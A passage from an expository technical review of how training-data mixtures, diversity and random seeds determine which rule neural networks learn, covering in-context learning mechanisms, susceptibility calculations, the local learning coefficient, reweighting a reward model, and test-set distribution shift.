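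The stable networks all ended at either 0% or 100% OOD accuracy. When one kind of statement dominated the data, most networks settled on the corresponding rule. With a more even mixture, some settled on one rule and some on the other, and more of them never settled. The accuracy of these unsettled networks kept swinging up and down, in some cases until the end of training.

Accuracy on new in-distribution questions stayed at 100% throughout, so the generalisation gap was zero, but the distribution gap could be anywhere from 0 to 100 points. From the training loss and ordinary test scores alone, no one could have told which rule a network followed, or that it was switching between them.

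*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) also examined networks trained to form questions. All 79 networks had perfect in-distribution accuracy, but they fell into two clusters, one for each rule. Networks trained to match brackets divided similarly.

These results fit the view that training leaves behaviour on new inputs undetermined, but they also show that this is most likely to matter when the mixture is more balanced, because the seed can then determine which rule is learned. When the data strongly favour one rule, nearly all seeds lead to it.

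### Diversity

The proportions of the two kinds of sentence are not the only thing that matters. Qin and colleagues also varied the number of different sentence structures among the centre-embedded statements, keeping the number of statements the same. (Two sentences have the same structure if one can be turned into the other just by replacing words.)

| Number of structures | Typical result |
|---|---|
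| Fewer than 5 | Training is stable, but the network learns no general rule |
| 5 to 20 | OOD accuracy swings during training |
| 50 or more | The network settles on the hierarchical rule |

Networks that saw only one structure applied the hierarchical rule to questions with that structure or a similar one, and guessed on the rest. The researchers found the same three stages when they made 99% of the statements right-branching and varied the structures in the other 1%, but the most diverse data then led to the linear rule. So diversity affected whether a network learned a general rule, and the proportion of centre-embedded sentences affected which rule it learned.

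*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) reports a related effect in a task where the network translates sentences into logical formulas. In training, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects. The test also uses them as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." Small transformers usually fail this test but have little trouble with familiar words in new positions. Some researchers have concluded that transformers are inherently bad at new structures.

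Moisio and colleagues argue that the usual training data explain the networks' poor results, because the data contain many different words but few ways of building a phrase. When they added other ways of building noun phrases, the networks did better on the test. Across their datasets, diversity was as closely related to success with new structures as to success with new uses of words.

However, more varied data don't always help. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) examined networks that learned two rules for continuing a sequence. Adding a little data from the second rule could stop a network from generalising on the first. Adding a lot could enable it to generalise on the first rule from less data on that rule than it would otherwise need.

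### Copying by position or by content

A language model can often work out a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. The training data can affect whether the model learns a general method for doing this or one that works only on prompts like those it was trained on.

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, analysed a simple case. Each prompt contains a special "trigger" symbol twice, and the network has to predict that the symbol after the first trigger, the answer, will also follow the second. In the training prompts, ℓ irrelevant symbols come before the first trigger and another ℓ come between the answer and the second trigger. If ℓ is 3, the first trigger is at position 4, the answer is at position 5, and the second trigger is at position 9.

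The network can find the answer by content, looking for the earlier trigger and copying the next symbol. A mechanism that does this is called an induction head. The network can also use a positional shortcut and copy the symbol about halfway through the prompt. This shortcut fails if the first trigger moves. With one irrelevant symbol before the first trigger and five after its answer, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is at position 3 and the shortcut still copies position 5.

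Let q(ℓ) be the fraction of training prompts with a particular ℓ. Kawata and colleagues measured the diversity of the prompts by the ratio

R = [largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ] / [sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all ℓ]

A lower R means more diversity. R is 1 if ℓ is always 3, about 0.27 if ℓ is spread evenly from 3 to 8, and about 0.20 if ℓ is spread evenly from 10 to 15.

The ratio R matters because prompts of different lengths strengthen different positional links. A prompt with ℓ = 3 links position 9 to position 5, while one with ℓ = 4 links position 11 to position 6. But prompts of every length strengthen the same content link, between a trigger and the symbol after it. R compares the strongest positional link with the total strength of the content link. If there are n triggers, each one gets 1/n of that total.

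Kawata and colleagues proved that the network answers all allowed OOD prompts correctly if R is below one bound, and fails on some if R is above another. Both bounds are proportional to 1/n, but they may differ by a constant factor, so the theorem doesn't cover values of R between them.

The proof concerns a one-layer transformer trained with one large step on each of its two weight matrices. The input at each position also includes the previous symbol, which a normal transformer would have to learn to look up. In an experiment with a three-layer transformer trained by a standard method, more diverse prompts again led to better OOD accuracy, but the transition was less sharp.

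In the one-layer network, the weights can contain both mechanisms at once, like the bird and background features in Waterbirds, and the data determine which is stronger.

### Training on part of the range of tasks

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how different the training tasks were from one another. Each task was a linear function, y = w·x, where w and x are lists of ten numbers. The squares of the numbers in w always summed to 1, so the possible tasks formed the surface of a sphere. Each prompt contained up to 50 examples of one function, and the network had to predict y for a new x. The researchers trained each network only on tasks whose w lay within a certain angle of a fixed direction.

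Networks trained on a narrow range of angles did well on new tasks from that range but poorly on tasks outside it. Once the range reached about 120°, they did about equally well on every task, including those pointing almost directly away from the centre of the training range. Adding noise to y moved the transition to about 135°.

An angle of 120° includes about 94% of the sphere's surface in ten dimensions but 75% in three, yet the transition came at around 120° in both cases. The share of possible tasks seen in training therefore can't be the whole explanation. The number of layers didn't affect the transition.

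When the prompt contained only a few examples, the networks trained on a narrower range of tasks outperformed ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear function, on tasks from that range. Networks trained on a wide range performed much like least squares. Narrow training gives a network information about which tasks are likely, so it needs fewer examples to identify one, but the same information leads to errors when the task is of a new kind.

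The number of training tasks mattered too. Networks trained on few tasks didn't generalise even to new tasks within the training range. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow range generalised within that range, and only those trained on many tasks from a wide range generalised to the whole sphere.

Goddard and colleagues describe this as a special kind of covariate shift. They also cite earlier experiments in which transformers failed when the distribution of x changed, or when the test tasks were at right angles to all the training tasks. So a network that handles one kind of new task may still fail on another.

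### What changes inside the network

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied the computations that produce such differences. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols generated by Markov chains. A Markov chain is a table of probabilities for the next symbol given the current one.

A network can predict the next symbol by counting what has followed the current symbol earlier in the prompt, which works for any chain. Alternatively, it can recognise which of the training chains produced the prompt and use a stored version of that chain's table. Recognition needs a shorter prompt but doesn't work for new chains. Which method the networks used depended on the number of training chains:

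| Number of training chains | What the network learns |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | It memorises the chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It first learns to count, then memorises the chains |
| Above about 7,000 | It learns to count and continues to do so |

The higher threshold is an extrapolation. Networks took longer to switch to memorisation as the number of chains increased, and the switching time appeared to become infinite at about 7,000 chains. A different estimate gave about 5,000.

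The two methods used different circuits. Networks that counted had an induction head. In networks that memorised, the second layer averaged information from the whole prompt into a summary of which chain the prompt came from. When the researchers replaced this summary with one from another chain's prompt, the network predicted the next symbol using the other chain's table. So training on a different number of chains changed the computation inside the network. The grammar experiments give weaker evidence about what the networks learned, because they measured only the networks' answers.

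Gibson and colleagues explain the threshold at 94 as a race between the two circuits. The counting circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorisation takes longer with more chains. Once one circuit predicts well, the network relies on it, and the other receives a weaker training signal.

To test this, they slowed the learning of the counting circuit without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they instead sped up memorisation by giving the network each chain's identity, the threshold rose about tenfold. They also trained 64 networks with different seeds on 94 chains. Some formed the counting circuit early, while others hadn't formed it after 50,000 steps.

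### A gradual competition

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain such transitions as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorising the training tasks usually gives a lower training loss than a general method, but it is also more complex, because the network has to store every task. They treat the network's prediction as a weighted average of the predictions of these two strategies. The weight on memorisation is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

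η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔC

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower memorisation's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔC is the penalty for its greater complexity. To estimate complexity, the researchers wrote each strategy as a computer program, compressed the code and its data, and measured the size of the result. They found α, γ and a third constant, used in calculating ΔC, by fitting the formula to trained networks.

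Early in training, N is small, so the complexity penalty outweighs the loss term and the network uses the general method. As N grows, the loss term can overtake the penalty, and the network then switches to memorisation. More training tasks increase the penalty, which delays the switch. If α is 0.5, for example, doubling the penalty with ΔL unchanged quadruples the time before the switch.

In the formula, the weight on memorisation rises smoothly from 2% to 98% as η goes from −4 to 4. But if a researcher tests networks with 64, 128 and 256 tasks, most of this rise may happen between two of those task counts and look like a sudden switch.

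With only three fitted constants, the formula closely matched transformers' predictions in three kinds of task, including under conditions not used for the fit. However, Wurgaft and colleagues chose tasks in which two strategies account for nearly all of the networks' behaviour, and they fitted the formula to prompts from the training tasks. It may work less well when there are more strategies or new kinds of prompt.

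Gibson and colleagues' experiment with the slowed circuit is also hard to explain on this account. Slowing a circuit doesn't change the loss or complexity of either strategy, yet it doubled the threshold. The fitted constants depend on how the network learns, so refitting them might account for the change, but the formula wouldn't have predicted it. The two accounts agree more closely about what happens later in training, when a network that has learned the general method gradually switches to memorisation.

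Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived the timing of such a switch without fitting any constants. Their training data were N documents of T words each. The words in each document came from one of D topics, and each topic had its own probabilities for the V words in the vocabulary. A network that memorises the topics has to estimate D(V − 1) independent probabilities from NT words. Once there are enough documents, the best possible learner's loss exceeds its final value by about

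D(V − 1) / (2NT)

With 512 topics, a 32-word vocabulary and 128-word documents, bringing this down to 0.05 takes about 1,240 documents. Twice as many topics would require twice as many documents.

The general method is to count how often each word has occurred so far in the document, add one, and divide by the number of words so far plus V. This works for any topic, and the number of documents needed to learn it doesn't depend on the number of topics, so a network learns the general method first if there are enough topics. One-layer transformers followed the predicted timing closely. With more data of the same kind, they switched to memorisation, and their loss on the training topics continued to fall while their loss on new topics rose.

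Differences between seeds can also make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose a change in the data gradually raises the chance of learning the hierarchical rule from 20% to 80%. A researcher who trains only one network on each mixture may see OOD accuracy go from 0% to 100% between one mixture and the next. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that variation between seeds can explain some sudden improvements in larger models. As the models grew, the fraction of seeds that succeeded rose gradually, although individual models tended to either succeed or fail.

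### From small networks to large models

Most of these experiments used tiny artificial languages. Qin and colleagues' grammar had 72 words, and they warn that their findings may not apply to larger models or to training on many tasks. Ordinary text is much less ambiguous than their training questions. Qin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which transformers learned the hierarchical rule when they were trained on ordinary text, such as Wikipedia, before the ambiguous questions. This supports the idea that other training data can determine which of two rules a model learns. But it also suggests that a model trained on a lot of English would rarely learn the linear rule for questions.

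There is better evidence that larger models can be sensitive to small changes in the mixture. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained language models on web text mixed with invented biographies. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographical facts when biographies made up 30% of the data, but about 80% of them when the share was 40%. Models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed similar thresholds.

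More training barely helped below the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 20% of its data, even after it had seen each one about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. Total loss is lowest when capacity is used where it reduces loss most. When biographies are rare, that means using all of it on web text. Once their share is large enough, using some capacity on biographies lowers total loss further, and the best allocation can change abruptly at that point.

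This experiment tests which facts a model stores, not which of two equally accurate rules it learns. Larger models also had lower thresholds, so a mixture's effect on a small model may not predict its effect on a large one. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, wider networks memorised more, while in Goddard and colleagues' experiments, deeper networks needed the same range of tasks as shallow ones.

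The random seed also matters outside artificial tasks. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. Some abilities appeared suddenly when a model learned the attention pattern that the task required, and the point in training when this happened varied with the seed.

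## The view that the effect of a small shift can be calculated

Qin and colleagues had to train new networks to find out how each change in the training data affected the grammar rule a network learned. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can estimate the effect of a small change from a single trained network. On this view, what a network learns responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and researchers can calculate the rate of response from how the network's loss varies when its weights change slightly.

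The claim is about what training on different data would have produced. It says nothing directly about how a finished network handles new inputs.

### Calculating the response

The calculation starts from a posterior over the network's weights:

posterior(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w)) · prior(w)

Here L(w) is the average loss on the training distribution, n is the number of training examples and β is a positive constant. If the loss is cross-entropy and β is 1, this is close to the ordinary posterior described earlier. A smaller β lets the posterior spread to weights with a higher loss.

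Suppose that a fraction h of the training data now comes from a different distribution, on which the average loss is L′(w). The new average loss is

(1 − h)L + hL′ = L + hΔL, where ΔL = L′ − L

The shift therefore multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights by exp(−nβhΔL), apart from a rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Weights that do comparatively badly on the new data lose probability to the others.

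Let φ(w) be any quantity that depends on the weights, such as the loss on some test set, and let ⟨φ⟩ be its average over the original posterior. Its average after the shift is

⟨φ⟩ₕ = ⟨φ · exp(−nβhΔL)⟩ / ⟨exp(−nβhΔL)⟩

When h is small, exp(−nβhΔL) is about 1 − nβhΔL, which gives

⟨φ⟩ₕ ≈ ⟨φ⟩ − nβh · (⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩)

The expression in brackets is the covariance of φ and ΔL, so the average of φ changes at the rate −nβ Cov(φ, ΔL). Baker and colleagues divide this rate by nβ and call the result, −Cov(φ, ΔL), the susceptibility.

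The covariance depends only on the original posterior, so the method needs no retraining. The susceptibility to a new distribution is the average of the susceptibilities to its individual examples. A researcher who has those values can therefore calculate the response to any mixture of the examples.

Physicists use the same result to study magnets. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) illustrates it with a simulated grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. A wall with one small gap divides the grid into two halves. The covariance between one magnet in the left half and the total for each half shows how strongly that half would respond to a push on the magnet. At moderate temperatures, the covariance with the left half was more than 25 times as large as that with the right half. The random fluctuations were therefore enough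 to tell which side of the wall the magnet was on, without pushing it.

### A smooth change that looks like a jump

Suppose that two solutions, A and B, fit the training data equally well and each has probability 1/2. We move 1% of the data towards examples on which B's loss exceeds A's by 0.5, and nβ is 1,000. The log-odds of A against B rise by

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5

so A's probability becomes 1/(1 + e⁻⁵) = 0.993.

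To apply the linear formula, let φ be 1 for A and 0 for B, so that its average is A's probability. The covariance of φ and ΔL is ½ × ½ × (−0.5) = −0.125. The formula therefore predicts a rise of 1,000 × 0.125 × 0.01 = 1.25, which would make A's probability an impossible 1.75. The formula is accurate only for much smaller shifts:

| Share of data moved | Rise in log-odds | A's actual probability | Linear prediction |
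|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.5125 | 0.5125 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.625 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.993 | 1.75 |

A's probability rises smoothly, but testing only the original data and the 1% shift would make the rise look like a jump, as with the gradual switch to memorisation described earlier. With a larger nβ, the same rise happens over a smaller shift. *Structural Inference*, which emphasises smooth responses, is therefore compatible with the abrupt responses emphasised in the view that the training mixture determines which rule a network learns. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) describes similar sharp changes when β varies and the data stay the same.

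The linear formula can also underestimate the effect of a shift. If A starts with a probability of 0.001, the formula predicts that a 2% shift will raise it to about 0.011. The shift actually raises the log-odds by 10, which brings A's probability to 0.96. A modest shift can therefore have a large effect even when the susceptibility is near zero.

### Sampling around one network

A real network has too many possible weight settings to list, so Baker and colleagues sample settings close to those of the trained network. They start from the trained weights and repeatedly take a small step that combines the usual push towards lower loss, some random noise, and a pull back towards the starting point. At each sampled setting they record φ and the loss on each example, and they use these records to estimate the covariances.

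The pull keeps the sampler near one solution. In the example with A and B, a sampler that started at A would never visit B, so it could only measure how the posterior around A would respond, not how the odds between A and B would change.

Baker and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 3 million parameters. It had two layers with eight attention heads each, which are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. For each head, they let only that head's weights vary and took the model's overall loss as φ. This gives each token, or piece of text, 16 susceptibilities, one for each head.

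The sign of a susceptibility, measured relative to the head's average, indicates whether the head helps predict the token. The susceptibility is negative if changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less likely, which suggests that the head normally supports that prediction. A positive value suggests that the head opposes it.

Baker and colleagues then looked for the main patterns of variation in these numbers. One pattern separated the induction heads, which copy repeated sequences, from most of the other heads, but it accounted for little of the total variation. In each layer, the largest pattern accounted for at least 95% of the variation and the second-largest for less than 2%.

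### Choosing data to produce a desired change

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the calculation in reverse. They choose a change they want in the network and work out which change in the training data should produce it. With only one property to change, the solution is simple. If example j has susceptibility χ_j, the smallest set of changes to the examples' weights that moves the property by Δ is, leaving out the factor nβ,

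change in weight of example j = Δ · χ_j / (sum of all the squared susceptibilities)

Suppose three examples have susceptibilities 3, −4 and 0, whose squares sum to 25. To raise the property by 1, we would change each example's weight by its susceptibility divided by 25. This adds 0.12 to the first weight, subtracts 0.16 from the second and leaves the third unchanged, so the property changes by 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1. With several properties, we would calculate the weight changes using a matrix called the pseudoinverse.

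Wang and Murfet's first experiment used the same kind of 3-million-parameter model. They scored each training token by the pattern that tracks the induction heads. The tokens with the most extreme scores were mostly parts of sequences that had already appeared in the text, such as later mentions of a rare biological term. Wang and Murfet then trained new models in which these tokens counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual, with four models for each setting.

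Giving the tokens no weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. With a weight of 2 or 4, the heads formed earlier than usual and copied more strongly. Models trained normally typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a weight of 4 often had three.

The effect lasted much longer than the effect of importance weighting in image classifiers, probably because a small language model can't predict every token of ordinary text. A weight of 0 also removes the examples from the loss.

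By itself, the result only weakly supports the theory. Anyone who knows what induction heads do would expect fewer of them in a model that isn't rewarded for predicting repeated sequences. The susceptibilities did pick out suitable tokens automatically, but Wang and Murfet already knew which pattern to use. The change also had side effects, such as altering the heads' susceptibilities to numbers and parts of words.

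### The local learning coefficient

A harder test is to choose between two rules that both fit the training data perfectly. To do this, Wang and Murfet needed a theory of which rule the posterior favours.

The posterior gives more probability to a solution if many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this by how fast the set of good weights shrinks as we demand a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near the solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own loss. As ε approaches zero,

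λ = −log₂[V(ε/2) / V(ε)]

Suppose that a network has two weights, a and b, and that the solution is at a = b = 0:

| Loss near the solution | V(ε) is proportional to | λ |
|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | ε | 1 |
| a² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| a⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

In the first row, both weights have to be close to zero. In the second, b can take any value in the neighbourhood. In the third, b is just as free, and the loss rises more slowly with a. The less tightly the solution constrains the weights, the lower its λ. Researchers estimate λ by sampling around the solution, as they do for susceptibilities, and multiplying the average rise in loss by nβ.

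When n is large and β is 1, the log-odds of solution A against solution B are approximately

n · (L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) · ln n

If the two losses are equal, only the second term remains, and the posterior favours the solution with the lower λ. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5 in λ, the odds in favour of that solution are 10,000^0.5, or 100 to 1.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues emphasise that if the losses differ, the less accurate solution can still be more probable while data are limited. Suppose A's loss is 0.001 higher than B's, but its λ is 5 lower. With 10,000 examples, the first term is −10 and the second is about 46, so A has the higher posterior probability. With 100,000 examples, the terms are −100 and about 58, so B does.

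Changing the training distribution can change λ even when both solutions get all the new examples right. A solution may answer a new example correctly even though slightly different weights would get it wrong. Adding that example then constrains the solution more tightly, which raises its λ and lowers its probability.

### Two rules for matching brackets

Wang and Murfet used the bracket task from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. A network has to decide whether a sequence such as "(()())" is correctly nested, and two rules fit all the training data. The Nested rule accepts only sequences in which every bracket is properly matched. The Equal-Count rule accepts any sequence with as many opening as closing brackets.

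The rules give different answers for sequences such as "))((", which have as many opening as closing brackets, but in the wrong order. The OOD test consists entirely of such sequences, which are absent from the training data. A network that follows the Nested rule therefore scores 1 on this test, and one that follows the Equal-Count rule scores 0.

The researchers measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks, this time using λ as the property of interest. They looked for examples that would raise λ much more for one rule than for the other and found two types. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". "Almost equal" sequences also have two extra brackets of one kind, but they tend to have more closing than opening brackets at most points in the sequence, as in "))(())". Both rules reject both types, so adding them to the training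 data gives no direct evidence of which rule is right.

The calculation predicted that almost-nested sequences would raise λ for the Nested rule and so favour Equal-Count, and that almost-equal sequences would do the reverse. To test this, Wang and Murfet generated more sequences of each type and trained 100 networks on each dataset, using ten random seeds and ten orderings of the data:

| Training data | Mean OOD accuracy |
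|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With almost-nested sequences added | 0.004 |
| With almost-equal sequences added | 0.497 |

All 100 networks trained with the almost-nested sequences learned the Equal-Count rule. Without the calculation, one might have expected sequences so close to being nested to teach a network to check the nesting. The almost-equal sequences had a weaker effect in the other direction, and many of the networks trained with them still learned the Equal-Count rule.

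Wang and Murfet also used 15 of the original networks to check whether λ had changed as planned. As predicted, the almost-nested sequences raised it substantially for networks that followed the Nested rule and hardly at all for the others. But the almost-equal sequences, which they had chosen to raise λ for Equal-Count networks, lowered it for both kinds, and most for Nested networks. This still moved the balance towards the Nested rule, but not in the way they had intended.

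The method correctly predicted the direction of both changes in behaviour, but in one case it got the sign of the underlying change wrong. Wang and Murfet suggest that the added data may have been too large a change for the linear approximation. If so, a researcher can't rely on the calculation for a shift of this size without retraining some networks to check it.

### Tests on larger models and physical data

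In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried the method on a reward model. Developers use these networks, which score responses to a prompt, to train chatbots. Reward models learn from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. The better response is often longer, so the models tend to learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Length is a spurious feature here, like the background in Waterbirds.

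Their test set, RM-Bench, compares a better and a worse response in different styles. On the Easy part, the better response is also longer or more elaborately formatted. On the Normal part, the styles match, and on the Hard part the worse response has the more elaborate style. The researchers estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs would affect the loss on each part. They calculated new weights for the pairs that should raise the loss on the Easy part and lower it on the other two, then retrained Gemma 2 9B, a language model with about 9 billion parameters:

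| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Reweighted training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 (a separate test) | 77.4% | 76.0% |

Reweighting made the model rely less on style without making it better overall. On ordinary chat questions, it lowered accuracy on the Easy part from 90.5% to 65.5% and raised accuracy on the Hard part from 29.9% to 65.9%. Accuracy on questions about computer code hardly changed. All figures are averages over five seeds.

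The worst side effect was a 44.1-point drop in accuracy on the Easy version of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The researchers suspected that the cause was 2,112 training pairs in which the worse response was a short refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. The method had given these pairs low weights, presumably because they seem to reward length. When the researchers restored the pairs' normal weights and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points and the improvement on the Hard part remained.

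They also tried a more detailed target, which treated five kinds of question separately. It almost eliminated this side effect, improved accuracy on the Hard part by 10.2 points and raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points. But accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points.

Reusing the new weights for other models, without recalculating them, raised accuracy on the Hard part by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 points for a larger one, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture. Much of what the method found must therefore be a property of the data that holds across similar models.

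These shifts were large. The typical weight changed by about half its original value, and 5.3% of the weights became negative. For those, the researchers swapped the better and worse responses. They also tried several targets and strengths and chose among them partly by their results on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory gave only the direction of the change, and that they needed experiments to show it still worked for a large change. The direction was more than a crude correction for length, because reweighting by length alone performed far worse.

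Another test used data from a simulated physical system. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to generate 16-by-16 grids of filled and empty squares. In every training grid, a connected path of filled squares ran from bottom to top. The grids differed in density, a setting between 0.35 and 0.6 that controlled how likely each square was to be filled.

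Most squares have no effect on whether a path exists, so the researchers calculated a susceptibility using only the loss on critical squares, which are those that must be filled for a path to exist, given the squares generated so far. The result suggested that sparser grids would make it easier to learn about paths. New networks trained on more of the sparse grids were quicker to learn to produce connected paths, and those trained on more of the dense grids were slower. Simpler measures, such as the loss at each density, didn't predict this as clearly.

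The results depended heavily on what was measured. The susceptibility for all squares changed sign near the middle of the density range, and mainly reflected which densities the model already fitted well. In a second experiment, a network predicted the motion of colliding particles. The susceptibility of its attention heads to collisions changed sign just as the network began to predict collisions well, while the susceptibility of the whole network stayed flat.

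In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend the method to networks that learn by trial and error. They argue that, in a simple grid world, the method detects stages of internal development that an agent's behaviour alone does not show.

### Does training follow the posterior?

All these calculations are about a posterior, but developers train networks by gradient descent. Wang and Murfet say there is some evidence that gradient descent finds solutions with high posterior probability, but describe this as a hypothesis. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also accept that training doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights.

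The bracket experiment gives some reason to doubt the calculation. With 10,000 training examples, a difference of 1 in λ should give odds of 10,000 to 1, so nearly every network should learn the same rule. Yet with the original data, some networks learned one rule and some the other. The two values of λ may have been almost equal, or smaller terms that the formula leaves out may have offset the difference. But the random starting weights may also have affected the result in a way the posterior doesn't capture.

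The earlier two-input network shows how the two kinds of response can differ. Training left its second weight, w₂, at 0.8. Now suppose 1% of the training examples have the input (0, 1) and the correct output 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent shrinks w₂ by an average of 0.1% per step, just as weight decay did, so w₂ gradually approaches 0.

A sampler that starts from the original network has a pull towards 0.8, whose strength we can call γ. If the loss is half the squared error, the average value of w₂ after the shift is

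0.8 · γ / (γ + nβh)

With nβ = 1,000 and h = 0.01, this is 0.73 if γ is 100 and 0.4 if γ is 10. Both the sampler and gradient descent move w₂ in the right direction. But the size of the change depends on γ for the sampler and on the length of training for gradient descent, so there is no reason for the sizes to match.

This may be why the method has been better at finding useful directions than at predicting amounts. In the reward-model experiment, the researchers set nβ to 300 for 74,508 training pairs, so β was about 0.004, far below the value of 1 that gives the ordinary posterior. They accept that little theory shows how closely their samples follow even this broader posterior. Hitchcock and colleagues did not systematically check whether their results depended on the sampler's settings, though they point out that the predictions still held when they retrained the networks.

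In some cases, the susceptibility is ill-defined, because the usual theory of small responses assumes that the system has reached equilibrium. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) analyses a model of learning that, without regularisation, fails to reach equilibrium under some conditions.

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, makes the related criticism that susceptibilities describe a posterior around the current weights, whereas a real change in training takes effect as training continues. Truong adds that the framework doesn't address whether a network would respond the same way if the change were repeated. Wang and Murfet's experiments partly address this, because the direction of their results held across many seeds, but the two researchers trained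 new networks from the start instead of continuing to train the old ones.

Truong measured reproducibility directly in a small transformer that was learning to add numbers and take the remainder after division by 97. Starting from 114 saved points in training, Truong tripled the weight decay for 200 steps, then compared the test loss with that of an otherwise identical run without the change. Repeating this three times from each point, with different random batches of data, made it possible to calculate

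ρ = (variance between saved points) / (variance between saved points + variance between repeats)

If ρ is close to 1, the response depends almost entirely on the state of the network when the change begins. ρ was 0.93 after 500 steps, 0.59 after 1,000 and 0.53 after 2,000. The checkpoints still differed in their responses, but the variation caused by randomness in later training grew much faster than those differences.

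Truong changed the weight decay but kept the data the same, and studied only one small task, so these figures may not apply to a shift in the training distribution. If they do, even a perfect calculation from the current weights would predict an individual network's response well for only a short time.

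## Does the ordinary test score predict the score after a shift?

Suppose one network scores 95% on an ordinary test set and another scores 90%. A shift in the inputs will probably lower both scores, and it may also reverse their order. The order can't change if every network's score after the shift depends only on its ordinary score and rises with it. In that case the ordinary test is enough for choosing between networks, and the shift lowers their scores without revealing differences in what they have learned.

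It is plausible that the ordinary test score predicts the score after a shift if networks learn much the same thing from the same data and the shift only makes the inputs harder. This is less plausible if the rule a network learns depends on the random seed or a small change in the training mixture. In the grammar experiments, for example, all the networks had perfect in-distribution scores, but their scores on out-of-distribution questions ranged from 0% to 100%.

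### Three reasons for a lower score

When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets, they split each network's drop in accuracy into three parts:

original test score − new test score = (original test score − accuracy on the original distribution) + (accuracy on the original distribution − accuracy on the new distribution) + (accuracy on the new distribution − new test score)

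The difference between a network's scores on the original and new test sets has three parts. The first comes from reusing the original test set. Researchers had spent almost a decade adjusting their networks to score well on the same pictures, so those scores might be too high. The second is the distribution gap, which is the change in score caused by differences between the kinds of pictures the two sets are drawn from. The third is sampling error, since the new test set is finite and might contain unusually hard pictures by chance.

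Sampling error can't explain the drops of 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, because 95% of the time it is less than about one point with 10,000 pictures.

If test-set reuse were the main cause, the later networks, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. They gained more:

CIFAR-10: new score = 1.69 × original score − 72.7

ImageNet: new score = 1.11 × original score − 20.2

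Raising the original CIFAR-10 score from 90% to 95% thus raises the predicted score on the new test set from 79.4% to 87.9%. The networks' ranking hardly changed on either dataset. Recht and colleagues concluded that most of the drop was a distribution gap, though they accept that reusing the original test set might have inflated every network's score by about the same amount. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, likewise found no sign of overfitting to the test set of SQuAD, a popular collection of reading-comprehension questions.

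A change in the test distribution can't affect the generalisation gap, but reusing the test set can make that gap hard to separate from the distribution gap. In the earlier example, a network scores 99% on its training examples, 92% on the ordinary test set and 80% after a shift. If reuse has inflated the ordinary test score and the true figure is 90%, the generalisation gap is 9 points instead of 7, and the distribution gap is 10 instead of 12.

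### Harder pictures

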